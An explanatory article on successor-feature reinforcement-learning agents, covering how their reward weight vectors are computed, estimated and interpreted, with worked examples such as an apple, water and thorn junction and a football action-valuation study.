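# Reward weight vectors in successor-feature agents: what they say about the current task

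## How successor features separate predictions from reward weights

Successor features store what a reinforcement-learning agent has learned in a form that lets it switch quickly between tasks. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. Many agents keep an estimate, for each available action, of the reward that will follow if they take it. A successor-feature agent computes this estimate from two lists. One holds predictions of what the agent will encounter after the action, such as how many apples and how many thorns. The other holds a weight for each kind of thing, which sets how much reward it brings in the current task. The agent multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds the products to get the estimate.

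The list of reward weights is short, can be inspected directly, and changes when the task changes, so it seems an observer might be able to use it to tell what the agent is trying to achieve. How well this works depends on how the weights enter the agent's calculations, so this section explains those calculations first.

### The basic terms

Researchers usually model the setting as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state s (such as a square of a grid or the joint angles of a robot arm) and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend only on s and a. The agent also receives a reward r, which may be negative. A policy π maps states to actions.

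The quantity to maximise is the return, a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward of the next step, r₂ the reward of the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is delayed by one step and as about 0.35 if it is delayed by ten. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. An agent that knows these values for its current policy can switch to the action with the highest value in every state. By a theorem of Richard Bellman's, the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

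An action value sums rewards over a long future, so changing the reward in one place affects the values of every state from which the agent might reach it. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with an agent that plans ahead using an internal model of its environment. That agent can handle a local change in the world by updating only the corresponding part of its model, but planning is slow. Successor features keep the speed of stored values and recover some of the planner's flexibility, at least when the reward changes.

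### From rewards to successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from one assumption about rewards. Attach to every transition (s, a, s′) a vector of features φ(s, a, s′), numbers that record what happened on it: a 1 in the first place if the agent picked up an apple, for example, and a 0 if it did not. Then suppose that the expected reward of the transition is the inner product of these features with a weight vector w:

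r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of features, with the weights given by the vector w. Barreto and colleagues note that in principle this assumption excludes no tasks, because one of the features could be the reward itself. But w would then have a 1 for that feature and a 0 for every other, so an observer could learn nothing about the task from it. The decomposition is informative only to the extent that the features mean something apart from the reward.

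The rest is algebra. Start from the definition of the action value, where E averages over everything that may happen once the agent takes a in s and then follows π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Replace each reward by its inner product, with φ₁ for the features of the first transition, φ₂ for those of the second, and so on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + … ]

The same w stands in every term, so it factors out of the sum. It is also a constant, so it factors out of the average:

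Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w

Now give the remaining average a name, ψ^π(s, a):

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The vector ψ^π(s, a) holds the successor features of action a in state s under policy π. Each component is the expected discounted sum of one feature over future steps.

Factoring w out of the sum requires the weights to stay constant over all the future time steps being summed. If water were worth more at night than during the day, no single weight on "water" would work, but separate features for "water by day" and "water by night" would solve the problem. Carvalho and colleagues consider the need for constant weights a real limitation in tasks where the agent should avoid something at one time and approach it at another.

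Successor features obey the same kind of recursion as ordinary values. For action values it is the Bellman equation,

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γQ^π(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π picks there: the value of an action is the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever the agent does next. For successor features the equation becomes

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γψ^π(s′, a′) ].

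Successor features put features in the place of the reward, so each component of ψ is the value function for a hypothetical task whose reward is a single feature, and any method that learns values can learn ψ. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest rule: after each transition, move the current estimate of ψ^π(s, a) a small step towards φ₁ + γψ^π(s′, a′). This rule uses neither the reward nor w. The agent can therefore learn ψ by tracking which features occur under a policy, and get w separately, either by fitting the rewards it receives or from a designer who sets the weights by hand.

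### A junction with an apple, water and a thorn

Take an agent at a junction, with three features in the order (apple, water, thorn) and a discount factor of 0.9. If it goes Left it meets an apple at once and a thorn one step later. If it goes Right it meets nothing at first and water one step later. Both paths end there and neither offers a further choice, so ψ is the same for every policy and the superscript can go. The recursion gives

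ψ(Left) = (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0.9)

ψ(Right) = (0, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 0) = (0, 0.9, 0)

Suppose that in the current task an apple brings a reward of 1, water 0.5 and a thorn −0.5, so that w = (1, 0.5, −0.5). Then

Q(Left) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55

Q(Right) = 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.45

and the agent goes Left.

If the water weight rises and everything else stays the same, Left is still worth 0.55. Right is worth 0.9 times the water weight, so it overtakes Left once that weight passes 0.55/0.9, or about 0.61. At a water weight of 0.7, Right is worth 0.63 and the agent chooses it. The agent has learned nothing new about the junction, and ψ is unchanged. An agent that stored only the two action values would have had to walk the right-hand path again and find the water more rewarding than before in order to change its choice.

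This separation helps when the reward weights change, but not when the environment does. If somebody moves the thorn to the right-hand path, w is still correct, but ψ is out of date and the agent has to relearn it from experience.

### Where the idea came from, and how the agent acts

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed that an agent should treat two states as similar when similar states tend to follow them, and showed on a navigation task that the usual methods for learning values could learn such a description. His successor representation gives each state a row of numbers, which are the expected discounted numbers of visits to every state in the environment. Multiplying that row by the rewards of the states gives the value, so the weight vector is a table of each state's reward. Barreto and colleagues replaced states with features, which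 extends the idea to continuous environments and neural networks and can make the weight vector very short. For example, an environment with thousands of states may need only three weights if only apples, water and thorns affect the reward. They did not claim the decomposition as new, and it had appeared before under other names, including in work on inferring a reward function from behaviour.

The predictions in ψ^π usually depend on the policy π, because what the agent will encounter depends on what it does. In a small maze that Carvalho and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent that wanders at random can expect 0.16 discounted visits to a certain distant square. An agent that follows the shortest path to the goal, which runs through that square, can expect 0.66. If an earlier task shaped the agent's policy, ψ may therefore reflect the rewards of that task, even though w holds the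 rewards of the present one. This makes the separation between predictions and reward weights slightly less clean than the equation suggests.

A successor-feature agent deals with this by keeping several policies in store, each with its own successor features. Write ψᵢ for the successor features of the i-th stored policy. When a new w arrives, the agent computes ψᵢ(s, a) · w for every stored policy and every action open to it, and takes the action with the highest result:

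π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. The agent repeats the comparison in every state, so it can switch between old policies. They prove that, if the stored values are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good on the new task as each stored policy, from every state. If the values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at a discount factor γ of 0.9.

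Adding a side door to the left path shows what the guarantee does and does not provide. The door is just after the apple, so an agent that takes it leaves before the thorn. Suppose the agent has one stored policy, learned in a task that rewarded thorns, which walks past the door and into the thorn. Its successor features for Left are still (1, 0, 0.9). With w = (1, 0.5, −0.5), Left scores 0.55 and the agent takes it. At the door, leaving scores 0 and walking on scores −0.5, so the agent leaves with a return of 1, well above the predicted 0.55. If the water weight is 0.7, however, Right scores 0.63 and the agent goes Right, although going Left and leaving by the door would have returned 1. A second stored policy that uses the door would add the prediction (1, 0, 0) for Left, raising Left's best score to 1, and the agent would go Left. With the water weight at 0.7 and only the first policy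 stored, an observer who knew w and the floor plan perfectly would still have wrongly predicted Left unless they also checked the agent's stored policies.

The same dependence appears when psychologists use the procedure to model how people generalise, as in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*. If the model stores every policy from training, it makes the same predictions in that experiment as a planner that evaluates all possible solutions, but if it stores only the best ones, its predictions on the new tasks are different.

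Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the distance between weight vectors to measure how similar two tasks are. Suppose the agent has stored optimal policies for some earlier tasks and its values are exact. Then its shortfall from the best possible behaviour on a new task is at most 2/(1 − γ), times the length of the longest feature vector, times the distance from the new w to the nearest old one. The bound can be very loose. For example, changing the water weight from 0.5 to 0.7 moves w by 0.2, and the longest feature vector at the junction has length 1. The bound is then 20 × 1 × 0.2 = 4, several times more than the agent could gain or lose there.

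In practice the method did much better than such a bound suggests. In the main experiment of Barreto and colleagues, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up or avoiding objects of three classes on its way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps a new task began, with the reward for each class redrawn at random between −1 and 1, for 250 tasks in total. The successor-feature agents collected on average more than twice the return of a rival method that also reused old policies, and that method collected roughly twice the return of ordinary value learning. Some of the successor-feature agents were given features that matched the object classes and the goal exactly, while others had to learn their features from the first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features reached good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suspect that this is because learned features respond almost everywhere and so give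 a denser signal to learn from. If they are right, the features that work best for the agent may not be ones a person could name, which would make the weights on them harder to interpret.

In a second experiment, by contrast, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of 12 targets, and the negative distance to each target was a feature. The researchers gave the agent a w with a 1 for the current target and 0 for the other eleven. Anyone could identify the current target from w because the researchers had specified it there. Practice on one target improved the agent's performance on the rest, including eight on which it never trained.

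### Taste or task description

Interpreters have good reason to look at w first. An action value combines what will happen with what it is worth, so values of 0.55 for Left and 0.45 for the alternative don't show whether the agent goes Left because apples have a high reward weight or because the water is far away. When the successor features and w are separate, an observer can break the 0.55 into 1 for the apple minus 0.45 for the thorn and work out which change in the weights would reverse the choice. Getting this from a deep network of ordinary action values takes a good deal of analysis.

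Barreto and colleagues interpret the numbers in w in more than one way. They point out that water and food become more or less desirable as an animal grows thirsty or hungry, and suggest that w may reflect "the taste of the agent at any given point in time". On this reading, the rise in the water weight from 0.5 to 0.7 means that the animal is getting thirstier. They also describe a producer whose goods stay the same while their prices vary, so that a new w is a new price list. They add that a weight could reflect how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is, in which case a low weight on water might only mean that the stream is running dry. Later in the paper, where they compare their method with agents that take a goal as an input, they call w "simply the description of a task".

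The comparison with thirst has some biological support. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) models an animal that learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food and water, and adds these values up, weighted by its current needs. This is the same inner product, with hunger and thirst in place of w. Millidge and colleagues built the model to explain behaviour like that of rats in an earlier experiment. The rats had learned that one lever went with sweet juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. When the experimenters put them into a state that mimics salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats went straight to the salt lever. Ordinary value learning cannot explain this, because it would raise the lever's value only after the salt had tasted good at least once. Changing the weights while keeping the predictions the same can explain it,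 although Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers explain the same behaviour by planning.

The equation Q = ψ · w holds wherever the weights come from, so it doesn't settle whether w describes the task or the agent's tastes. The two readings differ on whether the agent can be mistaken about w. In the four-room experiment, the agent learns its weights gradually from the rewards it receives, so they may still be inaccurate early in a new task. If w describes the task, inaccurate weights are errors that further rewards will correct. Barreto and colleagues even suggest that an agent might work out w from what it observes before it receives any reward, much as a shopper reads a price tag. If w is a taste, it is much harder to say what the agent could be wrong about. A thirsty animal that wants water, for example, has not made an error that more data would correct.

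## What a single weight means, and when it can be read

An observer can learn from reward weights only by knowing what each number refers to, whether the weights reflect an animal's thirst or a designer's instructions. This is easiest when a designer chose and named the features, as at the junction, where w = (1, 0.5, −0.5) for apple, water and thorn.

### Sign, size and ratio

A reward weight is how much the reward changes when its feature increases by one unit and the other features stay the same. The weight is positive if the feature raises the reward, as picking up an apple does, and negative if the feature lowers it, as treading on a thorn does. The sign also depends on how the designer defined the feature. In the robot-arm experiment, the features were negative distances, so a weight of 1 on a target rewarded the arm for getting closer to it. With plain distances, the same task would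 have needed a weight of −1.

The size of a weight means little on its own. If all three weights at the junction double, Left is worth 1.10 and Right 0.90, and the agent still goes Left. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves that multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies every action value of a policy by the same number, so the order of the actions stays the same. So an observer who finds an apple weight of 1 in one agent and 2 in another can't conclude that the second is keener on apples.

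Ratios between weights stay the same under this doubling and are more informative. With weights of 1 and 0.5, one apple brings as much reward as two drinks of water if they come at the same time. A drink one step later counts for only 0.45, so about 2.2 of them would match an apple now.

### Weights and contributions

A feature's contribution, wᵢ × ψᵢ, shows how much the feature matters to a particular decision. It is the weight times the discounted amount of the feature that the agent expects after the action, so the weight alone isn't enough. The contributions at the junction are as follows:

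| Feature | Weight | Expected after Left | Contribution to Left | Expected after Right | Contribution to Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Thorn | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.55 | | 0.45 |

If the water were ten steps further away, its weight would still be 0.5, but its contribution to Right would fall to about 0.16.

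Researchers already use contributions of this kind to explain the choices of reinforcement-learning agents. In reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward into named types and the agent learns a separate action value for each. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) displays these values as "reward bars", one for each type, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses them to explain single decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a variant that compares two actions type by type. At the junction, this comparison gives Left +1.00 for the apple, −0.45 for the water it forgoes and −0.45 for the thorn, which leaves a lead of 0.10. With successor features, an observer can also see whether a long bar comes from a high weight or from a large amount of the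 feature.

A large weight on a feature doesn't affect the agent's choice when neither action leads to that feature. If we add a fourth feature, gold, with a weight of 100, but neither path has any gold, the expected amount is 0 for both actions and the agent still goes Left for 0.55. Someone who looked only at the weights would think the agent was heading for gold. The choice would also stay the same if both actions led to the same discounted amount of gold. The weight could change the choice if the agent moved somewhere with gold on only one path, so it is better evidence of what the agent would do elsewhere than of what it is doing now.

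Contributions have their own weakness because they depend on the policy used for the prediction. In the earlier example with a side door, the only stored policy walks into the thorn, so the thorn contributes −0.45 to Left, even though the agent then leaves by the door and never touches the thorn.

The opposite of an unreachable feature is one that the agent meets often but that doesn't affect the reward. Barreto and colleagues tested this by adding 15 worthless objects, in six new classes, to their four rooms. The correct weight for each new class is 0, so predictions about these objects should have no effect. The agent still did somewhat worse with them, perhaps because it had to learn from experience that those weights were 0.

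### Changing the units or mixing the features

Suppose the designer measures apples in grams instead of counting them, and an apple weighs 100 grams. The feature for one apple rises from 1 to 100, so its weight has to fall from 1 to 0.01 to keep the reward the same. The agent behaves as before. But the weight on water is now fifty times the weight on apples, and an observer who overlooked the units would think that apples hardly mattered. The apple's contribution is still 100 × 0.01 = 1, so changing the units doesn't affect contributions.

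Mixing features causes more trouble. Suppose the designer replaces the apple and water features with "apple plus water" and "apple minus water". The weights have to change from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25) to preserve the rewards. An apple scores 1 on both new features and brings 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, while a drink scores 1 and −1 and brings 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The positive weight on "apple minus water" looks like a penalty for drinking, although a drink is as rewarding as before. Contributions can mislead in the same way. For Right they are 0.675 and −0.225, which still add up to 0.45, but the negative one suggests a drawback in a path that has only water on it.

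Both cases follow from one rule. If an invertible matrix A turns the features φ into Aφ, the weights that preserve every reward are A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The successor features become Aψ, and the action values stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the same rule for reading properties out of a neural network's internal activity, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends separating quantities that depend on the choice of coordinates from those that don't. Individual weights, their signs and their ratios all depend on that choice, but the reward that w assigns to a given transition, φ · w, doesn't. An observer who is unsure about the features can still compute the reward for picking up an apple, and will get 1 with the original features, grams or the mixture.

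### Desirability or availability

Even when a feature has a clear name, its weight can combine desirability with availability, as Barreto and colleagues point out. Suppose the feature is "reached the stream", the stream has water on 60% of visits, and a drink is worth 0.5. A visit then brings 0.3 on average, so the weight is 0.3. The weight would also be 0.3 if the stream always had water and a drink was worth only 0.3. When the rains return and the stream always has water, the weight rises to 0.5 in the first case but stays at 0.3 in the second.

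A designer can separate the availability of water from the value of a drink by using "drank water" as the feature. The agent then expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 discounted drinks after Right, and the weight on a drink is 0.5. The product is 0.27, the same as 0.9 × 0.3 with the old feature, but availability is now part of the prediction and the weight reflects only what a drink is worth. This makes the weight easier to interpret, but the agent adapts more slowly when the stream changes because it has to relearn its predictions. With "reached the stream", it only has to adjust one weight.

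Weights can also change during a task. In *VaDar* (2026), the agent works through a set of subgoals. The reward for each subgoal is a feature, and the weights depend on which subgoals the agent has completed. A change in a weight may therefore mean only that the agent has completed another subgoal.

### The distance between two weight vectors

An observer may also want to compare two weight vectors, for example to judge how much a task has changed. The bound that Barreto and colleagues proved on the loss in a new task seems to offer a measure. With errors of up to ε in the stored values, it is

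2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where i is the new task, j runs over the earlier ones and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. On any single transition, the rewards of the two tasks differ by φ · (wᵢ − wⱼ), which is at most φ_max times the distance between the vectors. Over a discounted future these differences can add up to 1/(1 − γ) times as much. The factor of 2 is there because the best achievable value may rise by this amount in the new task while the value of the old policy falls by the same amount.

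At the junction, the bound allows a loss of 2 even at a distance of 0.1. No action there has a value that high, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

The distance also depends on the units. If apples are measured in grams, φ_max is 100, and a change of 0.1 in the water weight allows a loss of 200, although the tasks are the same as before. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that the link between distance and performance depends on the features, and leave open how to choose features so that nearby vectors lead to similar policies. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) later stated the bound in terms of the largest difference in reward between two tasks, which gives 2 with either unit. With an extra term for the mismatch, this version also covers tasks whose rewards no weights can reproduce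 exactly.

Neither version of the bound measures how differently the agent will behave. Doubling w at the junction moves it by 1.22, so the original bound allows a loss of more than 24, but the agent's choice doesn't change. Raising the water weight from 0.60 to 0.62 moves w by only 0.02 but makes the agent go Right.

### Hand-named features: a football study

How well an observer can interpret the weights depends on where the features come from. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) describes a limiting case with a separate feature for every state-action pair, so that each weight is the expected reward of one pair. Each weight is easy to interpret on its own, but a large environment has thousands of them.

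Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, use only three features to value the actions of all 22 players on the pitch. They trained and tested their model on 95 matches from Japan's J1 League. For an attacking player, the features are:

- **Shot value:** the estimated value of a shot, at the moment the player takes it.
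- **Loss of possession:** the value of the ball's position to the opponents, when a possession ends without a shot and outside the attacking third.
- **Attacking-third occupancy:** 1 at every time step when the ball is in the attacking third.

The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, to reflect the relative importance of the features. They did not estimate the weights from data, so the weights are not evidence of what the footballers were trying to achieve.

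Ide and colleagues then raised the third weight to 1.0 and kept the predictions fixed. In the match situation they present, the highest-valued movement for one player changed from backward-right to forward-right. Because action values are linear in the weights, the model must predict more time in the attacking third after the forward movement than after the backward one, and the two movements must have equal value at exactly one weight between 0.2 and 1.0. Ide and colleagues describe the exercise as a sensitivity analysis. That seems right, because the predictions come from how the players actually behaved, and a team that cared five times as much about the attacking third would presumably play differently after the movement too.

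Even these weights are easy to misread. The weight on attacking-third occupancy is the smallest of the three, but the feature counts at every time step. The model uses ten steps per second and no discounting, so five seconds in the attacking third add 50 × 0.2 = 10 to the total reward. A shot counts only once, and if its value is a probability of scoring, as is common in such measures, it can't exceed 1. The shot weight of 1.0 also applies to different quantities for the two teams. When an attacker shoots, the shot feature is the value of the chance for the shooter and −1 for every defender, however good the chance was.

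Ide and colleagues compared their model with an earlier type that treats players as independent learners. For players without the ball, the earlier model ranked forward movement highest in 99.21% of situations, while in the new model no direction ranked highest in more than 17.63%. The two models differ in architecture and training as well as in their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that the three weights are well chosen. Across the league's 20 teams, average action value had a weak positive correlation (0.29) with the goals each team would be expected to score from its shots over the season, a result Ide and colleagues treat as exploratory.

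### Rewards of known tasks as features

In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues use the rewards of a few training tasks, called base tasks, as features instead of designing features themselves. The successor feature for each base task is then an ordinary action value for that task, and each weight is the amount of that base task's reward that goes into the new task's reward. Their agent moves around a simulated room and collects televisions, balls, hats and balloons. In the standard set-up, each base task gives a reward of 1 for one type of object and 0 for the others, so a new task that gives 1 for the first type and −1 for the second has the weights (1, −1, 0, 0). The agent did well on new tasks almost at once, including ones with negative rewards, which it had never encountered in training.

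Such weights are only as easy to read as the base tasks. In a further experiment, the researchers used base tasks with mixed rewards, such as 1 for one type of object and −0.1 for each of the others. With one such base task for each type, a new task that gives a reward of 1 for the first type and 0 for the rest has weights of about (1.04, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13). The last three weights only cancel the small penalties in the first base task, though they could be misread as a mild interest in the other objects.

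In another set of base tasks, one task rewarded both of the first two types of object, which made it the sum of two other tasks. With this set, a new task that rewards both types has several correct weight vectors. The same ambiguity arises when two features always occur together. The set also did not distinguish the third type of object from the fourth. The agent did worse on some tasks that rewarded those two types differently, but the overall effect was small. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the weights describe the task correctly.

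Barreto and colleagues also describe a case where the weights would be accurate but a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose every base task gives a reward of −1 for its type of object. A weight of −1 on the first base task then correctly describes a new task that gives a reward of 1 for the first type. But the best policy in every base task is to stand still, so an agent that relies on those policies can't be expected to collect anything.

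### Learned features without names

Many recent agents learn their features from experience. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) does this and calls w a "task encoding". *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) learns w and ψ together and scales each feature vector to length 1. The vectors can have many entries, especially in behaviour foundation models, which learn a family of policies without rewards and use a vector describing the task to select one at test time. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses 256 or 512 features in its main comparisons. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), a model for controlling humanoid robots, vectors with 128 entries or fewer led to poor performance, and sizes of 256 or more worked about equally well.

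This kind of training does not tie a feature to a single event. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) derives the best features for broad families of tasks. In deterministic environments, these are eigenfunctions, patterns that can spread over many states and are unlikely to match an event such as picking up an apple.

The numbers can also differ between designs. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) compares successor features with forward-backward representations, another common design for behaviour foundation models. Their task vectors differ by a factor of (Cov φ)⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix that records how strongly the features vary and how they vary together. If a single feature equals 1 on one transition in ten and 0 on the rest, and each occurrence gives a reward of 1, its successor-feature weight is 1. Its forward-backward number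 is the average of reward times feature over all transitions, which is 0.1. The forward-backward number depends on both how common a feature is and how much reward it brings, so it is low for a rare feature unless the reward is large.

An interpreter has to label the features before reading individual weights. This means recording events in the environment, finding out which features respond to which events, and changing a weight to see whether the behaviour changes as the label predicts. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) illustrates the labelling step with a network trained on brain recordings. Its 192 internal units had no obvious meaning, so the researchers linked each one to the orientation and flicker rate of the moving stripes shown during the recordings. They knew in advance which properties to look for, but someone studying an unfamiliar agent may not.

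It isn't clear that anyone has both labelled learned successor features and tested the labels by changing the weights. An observer can do without labels by computing the reward φ · w for transitions they recognise, such as picking up an apple or treading on a thorn. This works however the features are mixed, but with 256 features, w could also assign a high reward to an event that the observer didn't think to check.

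## Estimating the weights from observed rewards

Unless a designer sets the reward weights by hand, the agent has to estimate them from the rewards it receives. How far an observer can trust these estimates depends on the method and on what the agent has experienced. The methods below all use reward regression, which looks for the weights that bring φ · w as close as possible to the observed rewards.

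### Correcting the weights after each transition

The simplest method adjusts the weights after every transition. The agent computes the reward that its current weights predict, compares it with the reward it received, and moves the weights to reduce the error:

w ← w + α(r − φ · w)φ

The learning rate α is a small positive number. The rule is gradient descent on the squared error (r − φ · w)², with a factor of 2 absorbed into α. Barreto and colleagues minimise the same error by gradient descent in their four-room experiment.

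Suppose an agent starts with all its weights at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and picks up an apple worth 1. The error is 1, so the apple weight rises to 0.1. Each further apple closes a tenth of the remaining gap, which brings the weight to 0.65 after ten apples and 0.90 after 22. The water and thorn weights stay at 0 because those features were 0 on every transition. A weight of 0.65 may mean that an apple is worth 0.65, or that the agent has picked up few apples so far. Similarly, a weight of 0 may mean that an object is worthless or that the agent has never touched it.

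Gaps of this kind are likely in the four rooms, where each new task changes the rewards. The agent with given features has four of them, one for each class of object and one for the goal. All four are 0 when the agent touches nothing, so those steps leave the weights unchanged. Once the agent expects a loss from a class of object, it avoids that class. The agent moved at random on 15% of its steps, and after that point the estimate improves mainly when one of these moves takes it into one of the objects.

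The agents in this experiment received a signal whenever the task changed. Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent could instead detect the change by monitoring its error in predicting rewards, which rises when the old weights no longer fit. An observer can use the same check to tell whether a weight vector is out of date.

### Solving for the weights in one step

An agent that keeps its observations can instead calculate the weights with the smallest total squared error directly:

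w = (Σ φφᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φr

Both sums run over all observed transitions. With yes-or-no features, the matrix Σ φφᵀ counts how often each feature occurred and how often each pair occurred together, and the vector Σ φr gives the total reward received when each feature occurred.

Suppose the agent has seen two transitions. The first had only an apple and gave a reward of 1, and the second had an apple and water and gave a reward of 1.5. The average reward is higher for water (1.5 over one transition) than for the apple (2.5 over two, or 1.25), so simple averages would give water the larger weight. The matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), corrects for the overlap, and the formula gives a weight of 1 for the apple and 0.5 for water.

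This method, called least squares, needs no learning rate, and the order of the observations doesn't matter. But the matrix has no inverse if some feature has never occurred, or if two features have always occurred together. Ridge regression avoids the problem by adding a penalty, λ times the squared length of w, to the squared error. The solution becomes

w = (λI + Σ φφᵀ)⁻¹ Σ φr

where I is the identity matrix. For any positive λ there is exactly one answer, but the penalty pulls it towards 0. With a penalty of 1, a single apple that pays 1 gives a weight of 0.5, and ten such apples give 10/11, or about 0.91. A low ridge weight, like a low weight early in incremental learning, may only reflect a lack of data.

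### Learning the features at the same time

If the features aren't given, the agent has to learn them too. Barreto and colleagues did this in a separate phase, training a neural network to predict rewards on the transitions that an ordinary value-learning agent had collected in the first 20 tasks. All 20 tasks shared the network's hidden layer, and each had its own output weights. The hidden layer became the features, and each task's output weights became its w. Most transitions had no reward, so they discarded 75% of the unrewarded ones to balance the data. In later tasks, they kept the features fixed and estimated only w.

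*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua et al., 2024) drops the separate phase. Its agent learns from pixels, using a reward-prediction error together with the usual value-learning error. Combining the two guards against representation collapse. If the agent adjusted its features only to make successor features easy to predict, it could give every transition the same feature vector φ. The prediction ψ = φ/(1 − γ) would then be perfectly accurate but couldn't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

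Learning the features and weights together makes changes in the weights harder to interpret. The weights have to change whenever the features do, as they would if a feature switched from counting apples to weighing them. Until the features settle, a change in w may have nothing to do with the task.

### An early test on Atari games

*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) tested reward regression on features that an agent had learned without rewards. The agent, VISR, first played each of 57 Atari games for 250 million steps without access to the score. During this phase it repeatedly drew a random task vector with five entries and followed the policy selected by that vector. A second network was trained to infer the vector from the states the policy reached. It rated each candidate w by φ(s) · w, so training made each state's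 features point toward the vectors whose policies led there.

The researchers then switched the rewards on for 50 episodes or 100,000 steps, whichever came first, and used a different random vector in each episode. They chose a final vector from the same data in two ways. Random search kept the vector with the highest return, and regression fitted a vector to all the rewards. On a scale where 100 is human level, regression reached a mean score of 109.16 and random search 63.57. The medians were 8.99 and 3.45. Regression did better in 41 games and tied in one, according to the paper's text, but did better in all but two according to a caption.

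This was a strong result for regression because the data suited random search, with each episode testing one vector. Regression could still learn from every reward, even in bad episodes. But the low median means that the agent scored below 9% of human level in half of the games, so a few very high scores account for most of the mean. Hansen and colleagues also note that a game's rewards may not be linear in the learned features. Five fitted weights may therefore improve play without accurately describing how the game awards points, and the vector that best fits the rewards may not select the best policy.

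### When a coin always lies at the exit

None of these methods measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. For example, a task might have two features, coin and exit, with the coin always at the exit and a reward of 1 for reaching them. Weights of (1, 0) fit the rewards perfectly, and so do (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). After ten such rewards, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives each feature a weight of 10/21, or about 0.48. The even split comes entirely from the penalty, which favours the shortest vector. An observer who saw only the two weights would conclude that coins and exits are equally rewarding, although the agent has no evidence for this.

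Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, keep a record of what is missing. Their method, OpTI-BFM, maintains a running ridge estimate ŵ together with the matrix V used to compute it:

V = λI + Σ φφᵀ

ŵ = V⁻¹ Σ φr

The weight vectors that remain plausible form an ellipsoid around the estimate, which consists of every w with

(w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ) ≤ β²

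The number β sets the size of the ellipsoid and V sets its shape. Each observation adds to V in the direction of its features, which narrows the ellipsoid in that direction.

In the coin-and-exit task, the rows of V are (11, 10) and (10, 11). Its eigenvalue is 21 in the direction where both weights rise together and 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The value of 1 comes entirely from the penalty, because the data contain no information about that direction. The ellipsoid's half-widths are β divided by the square roots of these eigenvalues, so it is about 4.6 times longer in the second direction than in the first. With β = 1, the ellipsoid contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

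The ellipsoid also gives a margin for the reward of any transition, φ · ŵ ± β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ). With β = 1 the margins are as follows:

| Transition | After 10 observations | After 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and exit together | 0.95 ± 0.31 | 1.00 ± 0.03 |
| Coin alone | 0.48 ± 0.72 | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| Exit alone | 0.48 ± 0.72 | 0.50 ± 0.71 |

Collecting a hundred times more data of the same kind barely reduces the uncertainty about the reward for a coin alone. The point estimate settles at 0.50, which someone looking only at that estimate might mistake for growing certainty. Observing coins away from the exit is far more useful. If the agent finds ten of these after its first ten observations and gets no reward for them, the estimated weights become 0.08 for the coin and 0.84 for the exit, and the margin for a coin alone falls to 0.29.

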